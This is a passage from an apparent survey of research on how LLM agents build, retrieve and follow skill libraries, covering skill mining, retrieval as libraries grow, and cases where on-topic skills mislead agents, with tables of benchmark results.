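Translating a principle into code and back can change what it means, a risk that Nguyen and colleagues call semantic drift. The agent receiving the principle may misread it, or the principle may no longer hold given what that agent can observe. For example, if the advice is to defer to a less busy teammate but the agent can't see its teammates' queues, it has to use something else, such as the length of its own queue, and so follows a different rule.

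Nguyen and colleagues do not measure how often drift happens. Only about 9% of the revisions based on a principle improved the team, and 66% to 70% made it worse. But revisions based on feedback alone, which involve no transfer, succeeded just as rarely and made the team worse 73% of the time, so most of the failures probably reflect how hard it is to improve a working program at all.

In one of the published programs, the code contradicts its comment. The agent at the middle stage of the three-stage problem normally ranks jobs by importance divided by processing time. The comment describes favouring more important jobs when there is time to spare, which the program implements by raising the processing time to the power 1.2. Under the normal rule, a job of importance 4 that needs 4 units of time ties at 1 with a job of importance 1 that needs 1 unit. Under the modified rule, the important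 job scores 0.76 and the minor one still scores 1, so the program picks the minor job. The program was kept because the coordinator checks only the team's score.

Shared principles can also spread mistakes. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted corrupted principles, several agents could build the same faulty idea into their own programs, and the damage was greatest on problems where one agent's choices strongly affect the others. Selecting principles by their record of improving the team reduced the damage consistently but didn't eliminate it.

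## What goes wrong when skills are grouped and chosen by resemblance?

RELIC kept a revised program only if it raised the team's score. Systems that build and search skill libraries seldom measure effects so directly. Many group stretches of recorded behaviour that look alike, turn each group into a skill, and later pick the stored skills whose descriptions are closest to the task. At either stage, things that look alike can have different effects.

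### Tidy clusters of clicks

Hao and Li (2026), in *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, tested whether a program can find skills in recordings of computer use. Their main data set consists of 2,000 fabricated trajectories of office work. It divides into 8,290 stretches, each with one of 12 labels, such as "edit document" or "send message". Their method has three stages:

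1. The program describes each action by 15 numbers, which cover its type (such as click or paste), its position on the screen, its time, the length of any typed text and the distance scrolled. It starts a new segment wherever two consecutive actions differ by more than a fixed amount.
2. It reduces each segment to the mean and variance of those numbers, then merges similar segments until eight clusters remain. It doesn't use the labels here.
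3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, trains by reinforcement learning to name the sequence of skills that a task needs.

The clusters looked promising because five of the eight had a purity of 1.00, where purity is the share of a cluster's segments that have its most common label.

| Main skill in the cluster | Segments | Purity | Most common action sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit document | 2,803 | 1.00 | Click, select, type, format, save |
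| Edit presentation | 221 | 1.00 | Click, click, type, click, save |
| Organise files | 111 | 1.00 | Click, right-click, click |
| Transfer data | 110 | 1.00 | Click, copy, switch, click, paste |
| Export or publish | 71 | 1.00 | Click, click, click |
| Mixed | 264 | 0.66 | Click, scroll, click, click |
| Mixed | 2,176 | 0.46 | Click, scroll, click, type, click |
| Mixed | 2,534 | 0.28 | Click, type, type, click |

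The pure clusters contain only 40% of the segments, and the two large mixed ones contain 57%.

Training on these skills barely helped. On the office data, the model named the right skill at 20.5% of steps, up from 18.5% before training. A program that always guesses the most common skill scored 34.9%, presumably because about a third of the segments are document edits. None of the language models Hao and Li tried beat that program, and the best, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 30.0%. On WebArena, training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.8% to 44.2%, while a table of which skill usually follows which scored 78.8%. On BrowseComp+, a set of harder browsing tasks, the score barely changed, from 43.5% to 43.3%.

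Hao and Li also generated SKILL.md files from between 100 and 2,000 trajectories. These files predicted the next skill better than a simple hand-written table at three of five data sizes, but guessing the most common skill did better than the files at all five.

The export cluster is the clearest example of a tidy cluster that isn't a reusable skill. It is perfectly pure, but purity only measures agreement with a label. All 71 segments read "click, click, click", and no agent could export a file from that, because the 15 numbers contain nothing from the page, not even the text on a button, to show what to click.

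The summary also discards order, so copying and then pasting has the same mean and variance as pasting and then copying. Hao and Li consider this loss of order a likely reason for the weak results.

The clusters are probably tidy partly because the data is fabricated. Every segment in the five pure clusters follows one of at most two action sequences, and all 221 presentation edits are the same five actions, whereas real people do the same job in many ways. The rule for cutting trajectories also transferred poorly. On the office data, it found 80% of the true boundaries between skills, though more than half of its cuts fell inside a skill. With the same threshold, it found only 10% of the boundaries on WebArena. A threshold tuned to WebArena worked much better, but the tuning required WebArena's labels, and a new website wouldn't have labels.

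The experiment is limited evidence against mining skills. Models only had to name the mined skills in the right order, and no agent carried them out. The training reward measured how closely a plan resembled the labelled one, rather than whether the task succeeded. Hao and Li blame the whole pipeline rather than any one part. SCAFFOLD also starts from resemblance, grouping trajectories by the wording of their instructions, but it runs each new skill on a held-out task before keeping it.

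### The right skill, and the closest skill

A library of good skills can still fail if the agent picks the wrong one. In *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) measured the quality of the skills and of the choice separately. They used EconWebArena, a set of 360 questions whose answers are on live official websites, such as a central bank's exchange rate for a given day. GPT-5 wrote 50 skills, each from one solved question, and replaced dates, countries and similar details with placeholders. Each skill includes its purpose, preconditions and steps, with instructions for checking the answer and recovering from errors. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then answered questions in at most 30 steps. An answer counted only if the value was right and the browser ended on the right website.

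In one experiment, Quan and Liu gave the agent the correct skill. They wrote two new questions for each skill, keeping the website and procedure the same but changing the date, country, series or category, and ran each question three times.

| What the agent received | Success (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0 | 19.8 |
| The recording of the solved question, without its answer | 7.0 | 8.0 |
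| The skill written from that question | 49.3 | 15.7 |

The skill turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was uneven, with success rising on 27 of the 100 questions and falling on 12. When the agent succeeded both with and without the skill, it took an average of 2.4 fewer steps with it. Agents with the raw recording took few steps because they usually stopped early. The recording still contained the old question's details, but it was also longer and in a different format, so removing those details may not explain the whole difference.

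In the other experiment, the agent faced all 360 questions with the library and no indication of which skill was correct. For 150 questions, the library contained a skill from the same family, which Quan and Liu call a direct match. For the other 210 it didn't. The table gives success rates in %:

| What the agent received | Direct match (150) | No direct match (210) | All (360) |
|---|---|---|---|
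| No skill | 44.0 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| All 50 skills | 18.0 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Five skills retrieved by name and purpose | 48.0 | 14.3 | 28.3 |
| Five random skills | 41.3 | 12.4 | 24.4 |
| One skill, marked as optional | 46.0 | 11.4 | 25.8 |

Giving the agent all 50 skills was by far the worst option, even for questions whose matching skill was among them. The harm can be smaller. *SkillSeek* (2026) found that loading all 192 skills in a library gave the same pass rate as using no skills, but raised the token cost by 59%. With five random skills, the agent had 13 fewer successes out of 360, which could be chance.

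The five retrieved skills raised the number of correct answers by six on questions with a direct match and lowered it by five on questions without one, for a net gain of one. Quan and Liu ran each condition only once per question, so differences this small are weak evidence on their own. GPT-5 also wrote the skills from 50 of the 150 questions with a match, so the left-hand column isn't a pure test of transfer.

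The optional hint told the agent that the skill might be outdated and that it should ignore the skill if it didn't fit the page. The agent received the matching skill for the 150 questions that had one and the closest retrieved skill for the rest. On the 100 new questions with a match, it solved 45 both with and without the hint. On the 210 without a match, the hint lowered its success from 16.7% to 11.4% (p = 0.043). Permission to ignore a skill was therefore not enough to protect the agent. Quan and Liu describe runs in which a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after it had stopped making progress.

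They propose supplying a skill only if the website, the type of data and the page's controls fit its preconditions, but they didn't test this. As a rough estimate from their figures, an agent that received five retrieved skills for the matched questions and none for the others would have solved 72 + 35 = 107 questions, or 29.7%, compared with 28.1% without skills. If the gain on matched questions were 8.3 points, as in the controlled experiment, the overall gain would be about 3.5 points. Perfect filtering would remove the losses, but this library matches too few questions for the total to rise much.

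### Neighbours with the same label

Economic data make false matches easy because official websites often put similar figures side by side:

| The question asks for | A neighbour with a similar label | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| US dollars per euro | Euros per US dollar | The direction: 1.25 becomes 0.80 |
| The European Central Bank's reference rate on a date | The market rate on that date | The source and the time of day |
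| A share's closing price | Its adjusted closing price | An allowance for later dividends |
| The fee for a US immigration form | A surcharge or reduced fee for the same form | Who pays, and for what |
| An unemployment rate | The seasonally adjusted rate | Correction for the time of year |

Suppose a user asks for the market rate of the dollar against the euro on a certain day, and the library's closest skill is for looking up the European Central Bank's reference rate. Because the wording overlaps almost completely, the agent follows the skill, finds the correct page for it, and reads off the reference rate, which is plausible but not the rate the user asked for.

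The skill's own check would not catch this. The agent has to confirm that the value is the daily reference rate and not a market rate, and it did find the reference rate. One of the skill's preconditions could have caught it, because it restricts the skill to questions that ask for a rate reported by the European Central Bank. But Quan and Liu's retrieval step ranked skills only by name and purpose, so it never compared that precondition with the question.

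Agents can still make mistakes when the skill matches the question. Quan and Liu report that these errors often involved choosing something close to the right option, such as the wrong fee category or the closing price instead of the adjusted closing price. One matched skill led the agent to the right table at the UK's Office for National Statistics, where it succeeded in 14 steps. Without the skill, it had spent all 30 steps on a general download page. With another skill, the agent reached the correct section of the US immigration fee schedule but didn't return the answer, although it had succeeded in nine steps without the skill.

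### What happens as a library grows

EconSkills has only 50 skills. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, studied larger libraries using SkillsBench, a benchmark of 88 tasks that come with skills written for them. They kept only the combinations of task and model in which each of the task's skills raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. This left 38 combinations across two Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. They then placed these skills in libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills, most of which were written for the benchmark's other tasks.

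| Library | Used only helpful skills (%) | Used another skill (%) | Used no skill (%) | Fall in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only | 88.0 | 0 | 12.0 | – |
| 52 skills | 80.3 | 3.7 | 16.1 | 8 |
| 102 skills | 64.4 | 7.3 | 28.3 | 14 |
| 202 skills | 52.6 | 8.9 | 38.5 | 21 |

Song and Wei split the fall in performance into two parts. Skill shadowing is the loss from choosing differently when other skills hide the right one. Context overhead is the loss from having a longer list of skills in view, even when the agent chooses correctly. They separate the two by estimating how agents would have done in the large library if they had chosen as they did in the small one.

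When the library held only helpful skills, 88% of runs used them and passed 52% of the time, while the other 12% used none and passed 12% of the time, for an overall pass rate of 47%. With 202 skills, 52.6% of runs used helpful skills and passed 45% of the time, 8.9% used other skills and passed about 9% of the time, and 38.5% used none and passed 7% of the time, for an overall pass rate of 27%. Combining the small library's choices with the large library's pass rates gives 0.88 × 0.45 + 0.12 × 0.07 = 40%. The drop from 47% to 40% is context overhead, and the drop from 40% to 27% is shadowing. Using unrounded data, Song and Wei estimate context overhead at 7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and shadowing at 14, with a 95% interval from 6 to 26.

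Shadowing sometimes led agents to choose a similar-looking wrong skill, as the name suggests, but more often it led them to use no skill. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, the agent called `video-frame-extraction` in all 26 attempts. Its description seemed to fit the request better than those of the skills written for the task. Overall, the share of runs with only helpful skills fell by 35.4 points, and runs without any skill accounted for 26.5 of those points. Haiku's share of runs without skills rose from 19% to 66%, while Sonnet kept using skills and used a wrong one in 14% of its runs.

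*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, points out that Song and Wei chose tasks in which the skills were known to help, so the 21-point fall isn't an estimate of the usual effect of a growing library.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used 82 SkillsBench tasks without that selection and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. Three open-weight models opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when no others were present and 27.4% when 1,000 irrelevant ones were added. The share of runs in which the agent opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Agents seldom opened a wrong skill instead. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern in libraries of up to 30 skills, where most failures were runs in which the agent called no skill.

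The models could still recognise most of the right skills. When Liu and colleagues asked them to choose from the same 1,000-skill list without doing the task, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. They picked a smaller share when they also had to read files and plan commands.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant skills interfere because of their length or their meaning. On ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents opened 18.6% of the relevant ones, compared with 73.5% without any extra skills. Replacing the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with blank text of about the same length raised the figure to 63.9%, and blanking the descriptions alone raised it to 63.3%. Most of the drop therefore comes from the meaning of the descriptions, even when the agent doesn't follow them. Blanking isn't a remedy, because it requires knowing in advance which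 skills are irrelevant.

Libraries also differ in how easily their skills can be confused. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested models on libraries that differed only in size. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), the models chose the right skill 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The survey adds that the point where accuracy drops depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how much the skills overlap.

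### Can a wrong skill still help?

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, supply the main evidence that choosing badly may not matter much. They hid the skill written for each SkillsBench task in pools of 5 to 100 skills. The others were random, similar in meaning to the right one, or deliberately dissimilar. They ran three separate tests with each pool: an embedding model ranked the skills, an agent chose skills without doing the task, and an agent did the task with the whole pool available. The agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The table gives results for pools of 100, in %:

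| Other skills in the pool | Embedding model's first choice is right | Share of the agent's choices that are right | Tasks solved with the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 69.8 | 41.9 |
| Similar | 53.4 | 43.7 | 39.6 |
| Dissimilar | 93.2 | 77.8 | 36.4 |

Similar skills in the pool made the right one much harder to identify but hardly changed how many tasks the agents solved. Pool size also had little effect on success. As pools grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, averaged over all pools, while the success rate went from 36.4% to 39.3%. Jiang, Huang and colleagues conclude that opening exactly the right skill is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to solve a task, and that a related skill can partly help.

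The proposed explanation for why a similar skill might help is that skills often supply general procedures. In a separate comparison, a language model judged how skills had affected 528 runs. In 65.7% of them, the skill had mainly supplied a procedure, such as an order of steps or a check to run, and in only 4.5% had it mainly supplied missing knowledge. An instruction such as "Run the tests before finishing" works whether it comes from the right skill or a similar one. On 26 terminal tasks, Gemini solved 50.0% without help, 59.2% with a short template about checks and success conditions, and 79.2% with a full skill, so the template gave about a third of the full skill's benefit. Both the template and the skill came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, which inflates their scores.

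The evidence that a wrong skill helps is weaker than the flat success rates suggest. Every pool contained the right skill, and agents still opened it in 54% to 74% of runs with 100 skills. Gemini seems to have hardly chosen at all. It opened the right skill in about 66% of runs, and on average about 0.7% of the skills it opened were right. If each task had one right skill, as seems to be the case, an agent would get about the same figures by opening all 100 skills in two-thirds of its runs and none in the others. Either Gemini read nearly the whole pool or the program that analysed its records counted a listing of the folder as use. Either way, it did not pick a wrong skill and benefit from it.

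GPT-5.4 was more selective, and similar neighbours seemed to help it in small pools. With five skills, it solved 44.5% of tasks when the others were similar and 24.3% when they were random. It also opened the right skill in 72.4% of runs with similar neighbours, compared with 41.6% with random ones, so a cluster of relevant-looking skills may have prompted it to look at skills at all.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues also did not test an agent without skills in this experiment, so the flat success rate could mean that neither right nor wrong skills had much effect. In Song and Wei's 202-skill library, runs that used only unhelpful skills passed 8% of the time, about as often as runs without any skill. Those runs completed more of the individual checks, 64% against 44%, but there were few of them and they covered different tasks from the runs without skills.

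How useful a similar skill is probably depends on what the task needs from it. A skill for a similar website may teach an agent to look for the table view or the download button, and if the task has tests, the agent can run them to find mistakes. A skill that is nearly right is much less useful for a question about one exchange rate.

### Shortening the list first

The most thoroughly tested remedy is to choose skills before the work begins. Liu and colleagues compared three ways to cut the list to at most five. A language model can read the entire list, an embedding search can return the five closest descriptions, or a hybrid can do both: the language model writes several search queries, the search returns candidates, and the model picks from them. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the three open-weight models:

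| How the agent gets its skills | 1,000 irrelevant skills | 10,000 irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|
| No skills at all | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Agent chooses while working | 38.6 | – |
| Language model chooses first | 51.6 | – |
| Embedding search chooses first | 46.5 | 41.5 |
| Hybrid | 52.8 | 50.4 |

Agents that chose skills while working solved 51.6% of tasks when there were no irrelevant skills, so the hybrid and the language model recovered all of the loss seen with 1,000 irrelevant skills. Choosing first also cut total tokens per run from about 2 million to 0.55 million. However, it delays the start of work (typically by 19 seconds for the language model and 41 for the hybrid) and may leave out a skill that turns out to be necessary. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the hybrid gave the agent an average of 1.97 of the 2.52 relevant skills per task. Telling the agent to plan its use of skills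 before starting helped less. On the ten-task subset, it raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.6% to 44.6%, while the hybrid reached 61.1%.

Even the crowded library beat having no skills by 9 points, which matters to anyone thinking of deleting a library because it has grown too large.

Another option is to sort skills into a hierarchy, so that a model picks a category and then a skill within it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports that hierarchical choice or clearer instructions about similar skills prevented the sharp drop at 256 skills. Song and Wei recommend searching before the task and rewriting confusing descriptions, but tested neither.

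Retrieving five skills solved much of the problem for Liu and colleagues but almost none of it for Quan and Liu, probably because their tasks differed. Every SkillsBench task comes with relevant skills, so the best policy on that benchmark is to find them. In EconSkills, 210 of the 360 questions had no direct match, and for those questions a retriever that always returns five skills gives the agent five poor matches.

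### Using no skill

*SkillBrowser* (2026) drops candidates that score below a threshold, so it can return no skill. It also returns nothing if no skill can meet an explicit hard requirement of the task. A requirement is a better test than a score, because two descriptions that differ only in the phrase "seasonally adjusted" would score as very similar, even though only one meets a requirement for seasonal adjustment.

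Letting the agent decide whether to use a skill is less reliable. *Skill-Use* found that the models that used relevant skills well didn't necessarily avoid irrelevant ones.

*Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (Guo, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillApt, a system that learns from results when not to use a skill. It ran 240 combinations of task and skill, each with and without the skill, and recorded what changed. Both runs succeeded in 204 cases, only the run with the skill in 23, only the run without it in 7, and neither in 6. The skills therefore changed the outcome in only 30 cases, and made it worse in 7 of those. Recording only the runs with a skill would have made the library look excellent, with 227 successes out of 240 (94.6%).

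For a new task, SkillApt finds up to five earlier tasks with the same skill that are most similar in wording, and computes

p = (0.5 + Σ wⱼyⱼ) / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the similarity to earlier task j, and yⱼ is 1 if the skill turned failure into success there, 0 if it did the reverse, and 0.5 if it made no difference. The system loads the skill only if p is above 0.5. Suppose two earlier tasks have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the skill turned failure into success on the first and made no difference on the second, p = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.65, so the system loads it. If it made no difference on either, p is exactly 0.5, so the system doesn't. The system still uses resemblance, but only to decide which past results count, and those results measure what the skill did.

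On 160 new tasks in logic and medical calculation, the system succeeded 81.9% of the time when it had no records and so never loaded a skill. With records, it succeeded 91.3% of the time and loaded a skill in 26.3% of tasks. A language model that decided whether to load a skill without any records did equally well but loaded one in 98.8% of tasks. On these tasks, declining to load a skill reduced the amount of text to read but didn't prevent failures. The method also needs someone to run each task twice and check both answers, which is easy for a calculation but awkward for a task that places an order. Guo, Sui and colleagues tested only written skills, on questions answered in one go, and didn't try the method on tasks like the 210 EconSkills questions with no matching skill, where the closest skill did the most harm.

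## Why can a skill on the right subject still mislead an agent?

Skills can cause failures when an agent chooses the wrong one, but an agent can also follow a skill on the right subject and fail a task it would have solved without it. SkillsBench is useful for finding such cases because its tasks come with their own curated skills.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's current 87 tasks with and without these skills. They tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, with three runs per task in each condition, and a program checked every result. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7).

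On 13 of the 87 tasks, however, agents did worse with skills. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark. The drop from 16 to 13 isn't evidence of progress, because the benchmark has dropped some tasks and changed the instructions, skills or environments of others (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

The losses on single tasks were small. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, was a difference of four runs, and some drops were a difference of one. Several of the 13 drops could be chance. The ten tasks that gained most gained 67 points on average. But the benchmark favours skills. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues drew the skills from the top quarter of their quality scale, so ordinary skills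 probably help less and do harm more often.

Li and colleagues compared records from the harmed tasks and found three recurring patterns. Some skills led agents to use a heavy optimisation procedure when a simpler method would have produced a valid answer. Others replaced an approach that the model already handled well, such as writing the code directly, with a generic procedure. The rest required a solver or file format that the agents couldn't debug. In all three, the skill gave one correct procedure without stating when it was unnecessary or what to try instead.

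### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills for each task, in two sessions. The first agent read the task and inspected its files, then wrote skills without solving the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates in % were:

| | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
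| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Bad advice explains only part of these losses. In 10 of 12 records that Li and colleagues examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so they can't have misled it. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and on one task writing the skills used up the run before the agent produced a result.

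When the second agent did use the skills, it sometimes repeated mistakes that they stated as fact. One task required the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them by a factor of 1,000. In both runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by about a thousandfold, although every other step was correct. The curated skill warned against this assumption. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the guess wasn't absurd, but the second agent could not tell from the skill that it was a guess.

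Agents can write much better skills than the ones they wrote in SkillsBench, before anyone had tried to solve the task. Huang and colleagues found that skills extracted from finished attempts helped in 75% of combinations.

### Comparing runs that differ only in the skill

An agent that fails while using a skill might have failed without it. Dong and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs that differed only in the skill, keeping the task, files, tests, model (Claude Opus 4.6) and agent software the same. The comparison run had either no skill or a different skill on the same subject. The second option is useful for tasks that the agent never solves without help. If the run with the skill being studied failed and the comparison run passed, they treated the failure as one the skill may have caused.

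They took tasks from SkillsBench and from SWE-Skills-Bench, a set of 490 software tasks. For each curated skill they also searched two public skill sites and kept up to five alternatives whose names and descriptions had a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. A task with six skills allows 6 comparisons with a run without skills and 6 × 5 = 30 comparisons between skills. The runs produced 315 candidates. Dong and colleagues discarded duplicates, cases with weak evidence and cases where the test was probably too strict, which left 125. They then read the records and gave each failure one cause:

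| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent filled in something the task required with a wrong method, value or format | 46 |
| The agent left out something the task required | 36 |
| The skill's procedure was too long to finish | 4 |
| The agent put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent worked with different software or settings from those of the test | 13 |
| The skill didn't apply to the task | 2 |

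The first three rows, 86 cases in all, are faults in carrying out the task under a skill on the right subject.

The number in the last row is small partly because of the method. The similarity threshold removed off-topic skills before the runs began, and the agent could skip any skill that looked irrelevant. The table therefore shows how much can go wrong after an agent finds a skill on the right subject, but it doesn't show that off-topic skills are harmless. It also doesn't show how often these failures happen, since Dong and colleagues went looking for them.

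In the paired design, chance can also make a skill look harmful. If an agent solves a task half the time with or without the skill, a quarter of all pairs will show a failure with the skill and a success without it. Dong and colleagues tried to remove such cases by reading the records, which they admit takes judgement. To check their labels, they gave GPT-5.5 both records from each pair and the definitions of the causes. It chose the same broad cause in 117 of the 125 cases, which suggests that the categories are clear. This check doesn't test whether the skill caused the failure, because the researchers had already told the model that it did.

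### Four failures in detail

One spreadsheet task required net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent calculated

(exports − imports) / GDP

and in the comparison run it calculated

(exports − imports) / GDP × 100

For a country with exports of 300, imports of 250 and a GDP of 2,000, the first formula gives 0.025 and the second gives 2.5. The test reported that the values were about 100 times too small. Both formulas are reasonable, because many spreadsheets store 0.025 and display it as 2.5%. Only the task's wording determines which one is right, and the subject of the skill is the same either way. The agent clearly had the economics right, and in the comparison run the same model got the scaling right.

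In the wrong-folder case, the task was to add components to LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, and the instructions named the folder where the files had to go. The agent wrote components whose code looked correct, but it failed because it put them outside that folder. Dong and colleagues found that in such cases the agent often followed the usual layout of a software project instead of the path in the task.

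A third case shows how an example can cause an omission. The task was to write a demonstration program that retrieves passages from documents and gives them to a language model. Users had to be able to set the length of the passages, their overlap, the number retrieved and the model's parameters. The skill's example covered only the first three settings, and the agent made those adjustable but left out the model's parameters.

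In the fourth case, the agent had to add a file to openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. The project's copy was too old to run on the installed version of Python. With the skill, the agent installed a modern version of openpyxl and checked its work against that, but the test used the old copy, so the agent failed. In the comparison run, the agent repaired an outdated line in the old copy. An agent's own check is of little use if it doesn't run where the result has to work.

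### From example to requirement

Dong and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the agent trusting a skill on the right subject too much and treating its defaults, examples and templates as task requirements. Agents can easily make this mistake because a skill presents several kinds of content in the same form. On shop A, "close any pop-up" is always necessary, while "choose home delivery" and "choose Silver" only record what earlier users wanted. The SKILL.md format has no field that separates the two kinds of instruction.

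The skill is usually more specific than the request, which makes the problem worse. A user who asks for "net exports as a percentage of GDP" hasn't written a formula, but a skill may contain one, and the agent can copy it without deciding how to calculate the figure.

The same confusion can make an agent use more tokens and time even when it succeeds. Dong and colleagues found 182 pairs in which both runs passed, but the run with the skill used more of both, and more than twice as much of at least one. In 67 of those pairs, the main reason was excessive testing, rebuilding or checking after the work was done. Many of the skills contained checklists suited to large changes, and agents worked through the full checklists for small ones.

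*G-Skill* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns skills automatically. It merges all of an agent's attempts at one task into a network of states, then works backwards from success to find how many steps each state is from the goal. It scores each action by how many steps closer to the goal it brings the agent. In one household task, the agent started six steps from the goal. Going to the countertop left five steps, so it scored +1, and going to the cabinet left seven, so it scored −1. When the agent meets a similar state in another task, the system gives it up to three of the recorded actions with their scores.

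These scores are correct for the task that produced them. In one shopping task, the user wanted a product in the colour `b1-blue`. The closest stored example came from a user who wanted the same size in `b1-wine`, so clicking `b1-wine` had scored +1. The page offered both colours, and the agent clicked `b1-wine`.

In the other case, a stored example misled an agent about a fact rather than a choice. The agent was looking for an apple and had already checked countertops 2 and 1 without finding one. The stored example described an apple from an earlier episode. The agent mistook it for one it had seen itself, went back to countertop 2, and never found an apple.

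Both runs used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and Hou and colleagues chose them as illustrations without counting how often such mistakes occur. With the similarly small Qwen2.5-3B, skills raised the average success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 62.8% to 89.4%. When the system picked stored examples at random, success was 69.1%, so most of the gain came from finding examples close to the task, although the wine example was also close and differed in the one detail that mattered.

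### Names that outlive their meaning

In the cases so far, the words in the skill kept their meaning, but the same name can also have different effects in different environments. For example, two shops may both have a `checkout()` method, but only one shop's method places the order. *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (Hu and Huang, 2026) isolated this problem in a simulation.

Their agent is a fixed program, without a language model, that produces reports from order records. Each report takes three steps:

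- **Selection:** include all records or only settled ones (commands F0 and F1)
- **Revision:** keep every revision of an order, the oldest or the latest (D0, D1 and D2)
- **Unit:** treat the amounts as yuan, cents or hundreds of yuan (N0, N1 and N2)

The agent can't tell from a name what it does. The tools have three versions, A, B and C, and a random draw decides what each name does in each version. D1 might keep the oldest revision in version A and the latest in version C. The agent had successful records from A and B, and Hu and Huang tested it on C.

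The agent submits a report and learns which steps were wrong. It can then run small trials, each of which changes one step and tests it on the records of two orders, before it submits a second and final time. Hu and Huang ran 600 tasks on version C in ten simulated worlds, with up to three trials per task:

| How the agent corrects a wrong step | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Adopts the command that had the right effect in A or B, without a trial | 24.0 |
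| Tries that command first, then the others | 70.0 |
| Ignores the old records and tries the commands in a fixed order | 79.0 |

Adopting old commands directly clearly works badly here, and small trials rescue most of the tasks. But old records didn't help the agent choose what to try, and the agent that ignored them did best. According to Hu and Huang, this is because trying an old name can use up a scarce trial without revealing anything about the new version.

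The 9-point gap between the last two rows may be mostly chance. The random draw determines how many trials a task needs. Selection needs none if the first command was right and one if it was wrong, while revision and unit each need zero, one or two with equal probability. Of the 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 equally likely cases, 14 need three trials or fewer, so an agent with no information should succeed 77.8% of the time. The draw for version C doesn't depend on A or B, so an old record is as good as a guess, and the same rate applies to the agent that uses old records. Its results varied much more between the ten worlds, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points against 9.9. A set of old names can be mostly right in one world and mostly wrong in the next.

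With one trial, the agent that consulted old records succeeded in 21.5% of tasks, slightly less often than the agent that made no trials. With six trials, it succeeded in every task, because no task needs more than five.

On a real website, most names keep their meaning, so old records would usually be better than a guess. But a name looks just as trustworthy after its effect has changed. Hu and Huang's agent is partly protected because it stores the tool version with each record. If a command worked in version A, the agent can try it in version C but can't put it straight into its first submission. After practising on 24 tasks in version C, the agent got every report right at the first attempt, up from 6.2%. An online shop, however, doesn't announce a new version when it changes what a button does, or report which step went wrong.

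### Marking defaults as defaults

The simplest remedy is for the skill's author to separate requirements from examples, defaults and optional steps, as Dong and colleagues recommend. Li and colleagues similarly suggest adding fields to the SKILL.md header for a skill's expected cost, the limits of its use and a simpler fallback. Neither group tested its proposal.

G-Skill's prompts already contained labels of this kind. They described the stored histories as "examples, not instructions for the current shop" and said that product titles, prices and buttons belonged to the past session, but the agent still chose wine. A larger model might have paid more attention to them, but in Quan and Liu's tests, a hint that the skill was optional didn't protect GPT-5-mini either.

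Removing the detail is safer than labelling it. For household tasks, G-Skill deletes the numbers from recorded actions, so "go to countertop 2" becomes "go to countertop". For shopping, it changes only capital letters and spacing, so `b1-wine` stayed in the skill. If the stored action had taken the colour as an input, the skill would not have contained a specific colour for the agent to copy.

Labels and inputs don't solve everything. The author has to know which details are defaults and can't learn that from a single success. Turning the actions into inputs wouldn't have removed the apple, because it came from a recorded observation. Labels and inputs also do little for the 36 failures in which the agent left something out. The example with three settings was correct but incomplete, and marking it as an example wouldn't have added the fourth.

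### Rewriting the skill for the task

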